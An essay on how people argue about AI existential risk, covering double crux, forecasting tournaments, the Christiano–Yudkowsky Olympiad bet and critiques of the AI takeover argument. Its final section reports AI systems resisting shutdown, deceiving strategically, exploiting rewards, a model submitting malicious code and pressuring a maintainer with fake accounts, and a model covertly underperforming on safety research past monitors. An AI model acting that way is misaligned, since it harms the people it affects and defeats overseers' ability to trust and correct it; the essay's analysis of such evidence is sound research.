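A belief is a crux for you if giving it up would change your mind about the question in dispute. In the double crux technique, two people who disagree look for a crux they share. Instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, developed the technique, and Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* (2017) explains it with an argument about school uniforms. Suppose you want uniforms and a friend doesn't. You think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and your friend disagrees. That claim is a double crux if learning it was false would make you give up on uniforms and learning it was true would make your friend accept them.

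Applied to AI risk, Sabien's five steps might go like this:

1. Find a disagreement. One person gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a credence of 20 percent, and another gives it 0.2 percent.
2. Make it concrete. They agree on what counts as a catastrophe and who would have to cause it.
3. Look for cruxes, at first separately, so that neither copies the other. The worried person writes that nobody knows how to give AI systems the right goals. The sceptic writes that no AI system has ever seriously resisted its operators. When they compare lists, they find that both would care whether, by 2030, independent testers report an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.
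4. Imagine the answer and check the reaction. If the sceptic pictures that report and thinks "the test was probably rigged", they haven't found the real crux.
5. Repeat, until they reach something they can look up or test.

In the handbook version, Sabien counts it as a success when the two people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about AI, because they then know what evidence to look for. He also allows for messier cases, such as a person who has eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough to support it.

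According to the handbook, the technique "has yet to receive formal study". One reader described rationalists who argued about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched each other's beliefs for a crux when they should have opened a medical textbook. This is a danger in disagreements about AI, where two people can agree on a crux that neither knows anything about.

Sabien's definition also suits beliefs that flip from true to false better than it suits credences, which usually shift a little. Here are some invented numbers for the testers' report:

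| | Worried person | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of such a report by 2030 | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears | 28% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 12% | 0.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.19% |

If the report appears, the sceptic's credence rises fivefold, but the worried person's rises by more percentage points, so the gap between them widens from about 20 points to 27. If it doesn't appear, the gap shrinks to about 12 points.

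By conservation of expected evidence, neither person can expect their own credence to change on average, but each can expect the other's to. The sceptic expects the worried person's credence to fall to an average of 13.6 percent, and the worried person expects the sceptic's to rise to an average of 0.55 percent. Each expects the gap to narrow only because they disagree about how likely the report is. A good crux for closing a disagreement must therefore be something that the two people forecast differently and that would move at least one of them a lot.

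People can waste a whole conversation arguing against a position the other person doesn't hold. Members guard against this with the ideological Turing test, in which you try to state your opponent's view so well that people who hold it accept it as their own. The test measures only understanding, so someone can pass it without being persuaded.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, to find out why forecasters differ so much about AI. The previous year, sceptical and worried forecasters had argued for months in a tournament run by the institute and had hardly changed their views. This time it recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields) and 11 worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project,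 and other effective altruists had recommended the worried group.

For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The organisers asked them to find the cruxes that would most change their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, preferably cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

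The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Moving from the sceptics' final figure to the worried group's would still take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. They said this shouldn't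 be too surprising, because if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

The worried participants' best cruxes were also different from the sceptics'. Theirs were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems, so research that answered one group's questions would often not change the other group's views. The near-term economic effects of AI, though widely discussed, were not a strong crux for either group. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a better crux for both, which suggests that people were partly following each other.

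Poor understanding explains little of this. The organisers judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out that group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same point against Carlsmith, and it can change the answer a great deal, so the sceptics may have failed an important part of the ideological Turing test even if they passed most of it.

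The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the worried group. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large animals when humans arrived. A test by 2030 is unlikely to settle this disagreement about which reference class to use.

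### Recovering the disagreement from podcasts

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the same question in *Why They Disagree* without bringing anyone together. They had several language models read transcripts of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show with scientists and technology executives, and break each guest's argument into premises. The models then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, found about 7,500 contradictory pairs, and traced each contradiction to the premises behind it.

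Of these root disagreements, 40.1 percent were about causes, 25.7 percent about forecasts, 19.0 percent about present facts and 11.1 percent about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disputed whether a relationship with a machine counts as a real one, though that sample was small.

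Podcast guests often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5 percent of the premises about values. They could have missed some moral disagreement or invented some. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The result is also consistent with the adversarial collaboration, where people had two months to bring up their values. If the dispute is mostly about causes, evidence could in principle resolve it, but the collaboration suggests little of that evidence will arrive soon.

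### Why members bet

A bet makes both people say exactly what would prove them wrong, and it costs them something if they are overconfident. It also reveals something about their credences. Someone who risks a dollars to win b dollars, and gives the outcome a probability of p, expects to gain pb − (1 − p)a. This is positive when

p > a/(a + b)

A person who risks $10 to win $90 if an event happens seems to give it at least a 10 percent chance, and the person on the other side seems to give it at most 10 percent. The odds only set a limit on each person's estimate, because either of them might have accepted worse terms. Refusing a bet shows less, since people may dislike risk, fear that the other person knows more, or not want to tie up money for years.

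Careful bettors agree beforehand on the wording of the bet and on who will judge it. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a member took most of the conditions from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. A payment alone doesn't ensure that people change their minds, and the other bettor, Michael Vassar, asked how winning such bets could get them to do so.

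An ordinary bet on human extinction can't reward a believer who turns out to be right, because they would be dead. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose the sceptic pays $100 now and the believer promises to repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. At 5 percent interest, the $100 would grow to $163, so the believer breaks even if the chance of survival is 163/200, or 81 percent. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction above 19 percent should accept. But someone who simply needs a loan might accept too, and the sceptic has to trust the believer to save enough to repay the money, even though the believer doubts humanity will survive that long.

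Yudkowsky ran into a related problem with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy more gradually than Yudkowsky did. They considered betting on whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ended, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won until just before the end, when the money would be of little use to him. They eventually found a disagreement in mathematics that would resolve sooner.

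### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six very hard problems for the world's best school pupils. In November 2021, Christiano put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), they staked credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or 2, which is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement over Christiano's. If it didn't, the ratio would be 92/84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit.

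A commenter worked out a version of the bet in play money. Each man starts with 1,000 units. Christiano risks 333 and Yudkowsky risks 37. Christiano expects to gain about 7 units and Yudkowsky about 22. If AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with twice as much as Christiano.

Christiano also wrote beforehand that if he lost, he would raise his probability of economically transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden jump to far more capable AI from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Another commenter thought an observer should shift their trust by only about 5 percent, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his claim about doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky to a footnote.

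In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. It solved the first five problems but not the sixth. A Google system officially got the same score on the same problems (Willison, 2025). The original challenge had required an openly published system, but Yudkowsky had predicted only that the technical ability would exist. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. He had also given AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem, which by his definition was usually the sixth. AI has since solved well-known open problems in mathematics.

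Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that the medal showed little new ability, since earlier systems had already solved, or nearly solved, problems of similar difficulty. In 2022, commenters had warned that a medal would depend heavily on how many of that year's problems suited machines. The result is still evidence against Christiano's 8 percent estimate, but it bears only weakly on whether AI will take off suddenly. After the result, one reader wrote that they had lost track of which worldviews the bet was meant to test.

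### The persuasion tournament

While a bet is between two people on one question, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, on subjects including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote up their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered money for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

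Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments work poorly for existential risk, because feedback is slow and early indicators of the final outcome are hard to find. The organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on questions beyond 2030.

They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The median forecasts for 2100 come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and, for AI, from a summary on the EA Forum:

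| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI rows include only AI experts. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than their figure for AI, but only a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction. In a later survey, many of the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction if human-level AI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent and the experts' was 6 percent, so most of the disagreement remained even when both groups assumed the same technology.

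Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) thought this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they sought evidence for what they already believed and had little fear of being embarrassed by forecasts about the distant future. Karger and colleagues also noted that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

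Participants had simpler explanations too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, and he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He persuaded one sceptic that AI might learn to understand causality, but suspected the person had other, similar objections that never came up. Another participant said they often waited more than a week for replies to a forecast and had forgotten their reasoning by then. They also said their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

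Reporting only that "experts give extinction a 6 percent chance" leaves out that the groups weren't neutral samples of expert opinion. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The format of the question may also affect the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, because they either had settled views or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be as large as the gap between the two groups.

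Scores for predicting other people's forecasts don't show who was right either, because someone can know what a group thinks without knowing whether the group is right. The participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median chance of extinction by AI was 0.088 percent. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts with each other for years.

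### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

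| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad was almost the same as Christiano's. If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or six bits. But the results share a cause. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and someone who foresaw that would have done better on all four. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by a ratio closer to 2 or 3 to 1.

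The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

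Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

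Short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. Its correlations with estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. One likely reason is that the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed about what would happen in the short run, so they got similar scores despite disagreeing about extinction.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

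Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly its own readers. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

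| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
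| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on most of the tests but underestimated revenue by almost half. AI 2027, which appeared a few months later, came close on OpenAI's share of that revenue. The survey had given the forecasters an out-of-date starting figure, but even tripling a corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

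People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made short-term forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected them later. As in the tournament, neither side's short-term record was a reason to prefer its view of what would come afterwards. Some people expect test scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much, so a high score would not surprise them.

### What a good short-term record is worth

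A good record is a reason to trust someone on similar questions over a similar period, especially where they have past data to extend. The record is more convincing if the person also beat a simple trend line, which many good forecasters haven't done. For a question about next year's test scores, the median of several informed people's forecasts is probably the best guide most readers can get.

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years, so those records are a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction. A commenter on the adversarial collaboration argued that if a long argument can't move intelligent people with excellent records, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. This would be more convincing if the records covered AI, and in the tournament superforecasters were more surprised by AI progress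 than the experts were. The experts were right that AI would improve quickly, but that is only weak evidence that they are right about extinction, because most of the sceptics in the collaboration also expected very powerful AI this century without expecting it to kill everyone.

Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33 percent, and he lowered it to between 20 and 25 percent in response to the tournament's results. He gave some weight to the forecasters' records, but he trusted the forecasters less because of McCluskey's account of their arguments. This seems a reasonable way to treat such records, though his new estimate was still several times the experts' median.

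More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, and a no would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09. Either result would be evidence about how fast AI arrives, but the two groups would still disagree about whether it is likely to kill people.

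## Judging the argument that AI will take over

Many sceptics and most worried forecasters expect AI to surpass people this century. They disagree about whether it would then take control. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. People will build AI systems much more capable than themselves.
2. Training won't reliably give these systems the goals their makers intend.
3. Many of the goals they might acquire instead conflict with human survival or freedom.
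4. Systems with such goals could defeat the people who tried to stop them.
5. The loss would be permanent.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini ask similar questions for philosophers: why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would be a catastrophe, and why anyone would build them anyway. They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, not to prove them.

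Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a much higher probability in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task) using anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander guesses that their institute, MIRI, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95 to 99 percent. The book's title already assumes that someone builds the AI, which leaves the other four premises. To reach 95 percent, these need an average probability of almost 99 percent each, given the ones before. Giving each 56 percent would yield about 10 percent.

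A reader can therefore think every premise is more likely than not and still reject the claim in the book's title, and most sympathetic reviewers did something like this. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees, as he writes in his *Book Review*. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 percent. From outside the community, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the thesis unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before anyone builds one.

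### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares support their doubts about AI training by comparing it to human evolution. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains, natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sugar instead of a desire for energy. Once people had more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. AI developers likewise reward behaviour and can't directly give an AI the wish to help. An AI rewarded for making people express approval might one day drug them into expressing it.

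The comparison is useful to the extent that the same causes operate in both cases. Evolution and AI training both select for behaviour, and both can produce motives whose effects change when new options appear. But AI training, unlike evolution, is run by engineers. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, pointed out in his review that developers can test an AI in many situations, including ones designed to trip it up. They can shape its behaviour in much finer detail than evolution could, look inside it to some extent, and train it away from seeking power.

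A LessWrong member replied that MacAskill had treated the analogy as the whole argument. The member thought it showed only that the link between training and goals is complicated. In the member's view, the pessimistic conclusion also requires the problems to be hard to spot and hard to fix, and some of them to appear only after an AI has thought hard about its goals or built other AIs. The member acknowledged that the chapter briefly supports the claim that the problems are hard to spot, but not that they are hard to fix. Another member doubted that many readers would have understood the book this way.

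Small experiments support the basic point without relying on the comparison with evolution. Bales and colleagues describe a system that developers rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It steered in circles collecting points instead of racing, because the developers had rewarded the wrong thing. In another experiment, the reward was fine, but the system learned a habit that was useful only in training. It learned to collect shields while monsters were attacking it, and went on collecting them in places with no monsters. Neither system was dangerous, and neither experiment shows how often such faults would survive careful testing.

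The pessimists' best argument is that developers can't observe how an AI behaves when it has the power to take over until it has that power. One LessWrong member compared this to testing how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, since the person wouldn't believe the scenario. The argument describes a mechanism, so people can debate how much a less extreme test would reveal.

An AI's motives might also be less alien than the analogy suggests. In *More Was Possible*, Collier notes that developers train today's most capable systems on human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots have encouraged dependency or delusions, the explanation has been the familiar one that flattery keeps users engaged, which is profitable. Collier identifies as a rationalist and worries about superintelligence, but thinks the book makes a poor case for that worry.

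### Counting possible goals

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that only a tiny share of the drives an AI might develop would be good for people in all circumstances, so the AI is very unlikely to end up with one of them. This kind of counting argument works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance, but developers don't pick an AI's goals at random.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar counting would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in a set of training pictures, and is then given 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new pictures, or about 10³⁰, all compatible with a perfect score in training. Fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of them gets even 90 pictures right. Counting labellings would therefore suggest that the network is almost certain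 to do badly, yet networks routinely get this many right, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

This refutes the bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that an AI's goals will be good. The new pictures resemble the old ones, whereas an AI that could take over would be in a situation unlike any in its training. The system that hoarded shields also did well until its surroundings changed. Pessimists can repair their argument by explaining why training would favour bad goals, for example because such goals are simpler or earn just as much reward. They would then need evidence about how training works, and the number of possible goals would no longer matter.

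Bales and colleagues report a similar objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who noted that human intentions and training methods limit the goals that AI systems will have. They add that critics of the takeover argument also overlook these limits. One philosopher concluded that some kinds of power-seeking aren't useful for most goals, but he had assumed that an AI's desires were drawn at random.

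A better reason to expect conflict is that money, computers and staying switched on help with a wide range of goals. An AI that only wanted to prove theorems could use money to buy more computing power. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. People destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, though most of them have nothing against orangutans, and an AI could likewise harm people without malice. But an AI might have goals that don't reward gaining power without limit, so the argument again depends on which goals training tends to produce.

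### Only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence because a failure would kill everyone. Collier objects that this assumes a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps from below human ability to far above it, so that researchers learn almost nothing from working on earlier systems. Collier counts two sentences about fast takeoff in their book. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, and Collier disagreed.

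Yudkowsky and Soares are right that, however gradual progress is, some AI will be the first that could take over, and all earlier tests will have been on systems that couldn't. But if progress is gradual, that AI will closely resemble the one before it, which people will have had a chance to study. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp break between the two systems.

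Rob Bensinger defended the book on this point in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, endorsing another member's remark that the book treats current safety work as insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked in the comments how anyone could be so sure that safety work would be insufficient, even with help from AI systems of roughly human ability and the extra time gained by controlling them. This objection is stronger than Collier's because it applies at any speed of progress. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that people will learn enough, but the book's conclusion requires near certainty that they won't.

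One argument for AI takeover compares a conflict with superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program. You can be sure that it will beat you without knowing which moves it will make. That is a fair reply to someone who demands a detailed plan of conquest. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a weaker player with a large enough head start can win. People currently have a head start over AI because they own the factories and power stations. Kraus adds that an AI might also have to defeat billions of other capable AI agents. However, an AI may not have to win a fight. Bales and colleagues note that people may hand over power voluntarily because AI systems are useful, and that large numbers of cooperating copies could be powerful even if no single one was a genius.

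*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the danger with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its company and starts a pandemic. A new technique makes Sable suddenly more capable when it runs on more chips. Alexander complained that the technique seemed designed to justify Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation of a sudden change. He wrote that if they think something like it is likely, their disagreement with everyone else depends on it, and they should defend it.

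Kraus noticed that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when the story begins, yet its makers do hardly any safety testing and no country has meaningful AI laws. In reality, by late 2026 companies were testing their models for dangerous behaviour and some governments had passed laws. The story was meant only as an example, so this mismatch is weak evidence against the thesis, but it is a better reason for readers to discount any confidence they got from the story.

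### Whether a long argument is a weak one

Some people distrust the argument because it has so many steps. In *Most Arguments for AI Doom Are Either Bad or Weak*, Logan Zoellner ignores the bad arguments, which are long lists of claims without enough evidence. The weak ones are versions of the claim that advanced AI will be powerful and that powerful systems are unpredictable, and he counts them all together as one bit of evidence. He thinks a strong argument should fit into a sentence or two, because every added detail is another chance to be wrong.

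One bit of evidence would raise a credence of 13 percent to 23 percent, not to 30 percent as Zoellner calculates. It doubles the odds from 13:87 to 26:87, which is about 0.30 as a ratio but 26/113 as a probability. The mistake doesn't affect his main point.

One reply was that an argument's length depends on how much the speaker and listener already agree on. A newcomer needs to hear what training is and why people expect it to produce agents, while someone in the field doesn't. Extra sentences can also add support. If you think a premise is 50 percent likely and then hear an argument for it with a likelihood ratio of 3, the premise becomes 75 percent likely even though the case is now longer.

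Another member answered that leaving out a premise doesn't make the conclusion more probable. If an argument needs AI systems to have stable goals, that claim has to be true whether or not anyone states it. Both replies are right, and together they suggest that removing one claim at a time is a better test than length. If the conclusion no longer follows without a claim, that claim is a necessary step and its probability has to be multiplied in. The other claims are explanations, extra support or alternative routes to the conclusion.

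Zoellner's own example of a good short argument shows why length is misleading. He says that nuclear power costs more than solar because regulators require it to be as safe as possible. This argument fits into one sentence but assumes that regulation accounts for most of the difference in cost. Arguments that humanity will survive also have unstated steps. A third member compared the dispute to people arguing, before the engine was invented, about whether anyone could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. Both sides would have decent arguments, and the answer would depend on the engineering and the driver.

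Alexander thinks one version of the many-steps objection is reasonable. Very capable AI might take decades to arrive, more decades to spread through the economy, and longer still to become stronger than people, so the danger could be a century away. He answers that it is hard to choose probabilities for these steps that leave less than a 5 or 10 percent chance of the full disaster within a decade. He doesn't show the calculation, so a sceptic with different numbers can't tell which step to reconsider.

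### Popular counterarguments

Sceptics' arguments deserve the same treatment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes three from the press and rewrites them as premises and conclusions.

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. The paper found little evidence for this. California's governor, for example, signed laws on faked images but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. Even if the complaint were true, it wouldn't make a takeover less likely. The complaint is about what people should focus on, so all five premises of the argument could still be true.

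Other critics say that AI is dangerous only because people are reckless or foolish, so dealing with human failings is enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every careless decision counts as a human failing, then every technological disaster involves one, and we learn nothing about AI in particular from the claim. Finding out which failings matter most would still require studying how a takeover might happen.

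The third argument is that people will have many chances to intervene. They can decide not to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. According to the paper, intervening is more promising before a superintelligence is built than afterwards, but it is doubtful that people would recognise the danger in time and cooperate. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. One author works for that institute, though this doesn't make the point wrong.

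Their answer to the objection that people could switch off a superintelligence is weaker. They define a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion and planning, and infer that it would already have copied itself elsewhere or made itself indispensable. A sceptic can accept that such a system would be hard to stop and still doubt that the first dangerous AI will be like that, since the definition doesn't establish what people will build. The first dangerous AI might be brilliant at programming but poor at keeping secrets.

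Critics also bring up past predictions of doom. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed prediction is a good reason to give Yudkowsky's confidence less weight, but a much weaker reason to doubt an argument whose steps other people can examine.

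Alexander scorns people who say that nothing can happen for the first time, or who demand an exact mathematical model of AI risk but not of the dangers they worry about themselves. He takes a different objection more seriously. People hear about many possible catastrophes, from falling sperm counts to dying insects, and mostly wait for better evidence. If they had acted drastically on every warning, they would have upended society dozens of times for disasters that never came. Fear of overpopulation did lead governments to sterilise millions of people by force. But waiting for better evidence also left countries unprepared for COVID when it was still confined to China.

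Alexander thinks AI deserves an exception, partly because it would be too late to react once a superintelligence existed. He admits that he has no conclusive argument for this and relies on practical judgement. He also imagines a critic telling him that he took up AI in his twenties, when everyone needs a crusade, and now finds other people's crusades inconvenient.

### What AI systems have done

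By late 2026, people no longer had to rely entirely on analogies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control. Three of its authors graded each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A single failing grade made a result "speculative". Most of the others were "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the evidence. Some studies covered several properties, so the table adds up to more than 19.

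| Property | Results for | Results against | Overall grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting independently on complex goals | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in its reward | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
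| Knowing what it is and when it is being tested | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Deceiving people strategically | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

The grades describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. In the shutdown experiments, for example, researchers put the systems in artificial crises and often gave them an explicit goal. A system might have been playing a role or solving the problem in the only way the scenario allowed. None of the studies earned the top grade for whether its results would hold in ordinary use.

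This is a sensible way to read experiments, but the rule about failing grades discards information. Under Bayes' rule, a flaw in a study brings its likelihood ratio closer to 1, but the study may still be useful evidence. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and admit that this probably favoured striking results over experiments where nothing happened. They also covered only systems available up to mid-2025. They don't combine the eight grades into an estimate of the total risk, because nobody knows how the properties work together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find the same gap more widely, with researchers now better at describing AI catastrophes but still short of methods for assigning them probabilities.

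Newer findings are more worrying. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and security safeguards off, and the institute reported no harm. In replays of the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models quietly did worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. The behaviour was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks.

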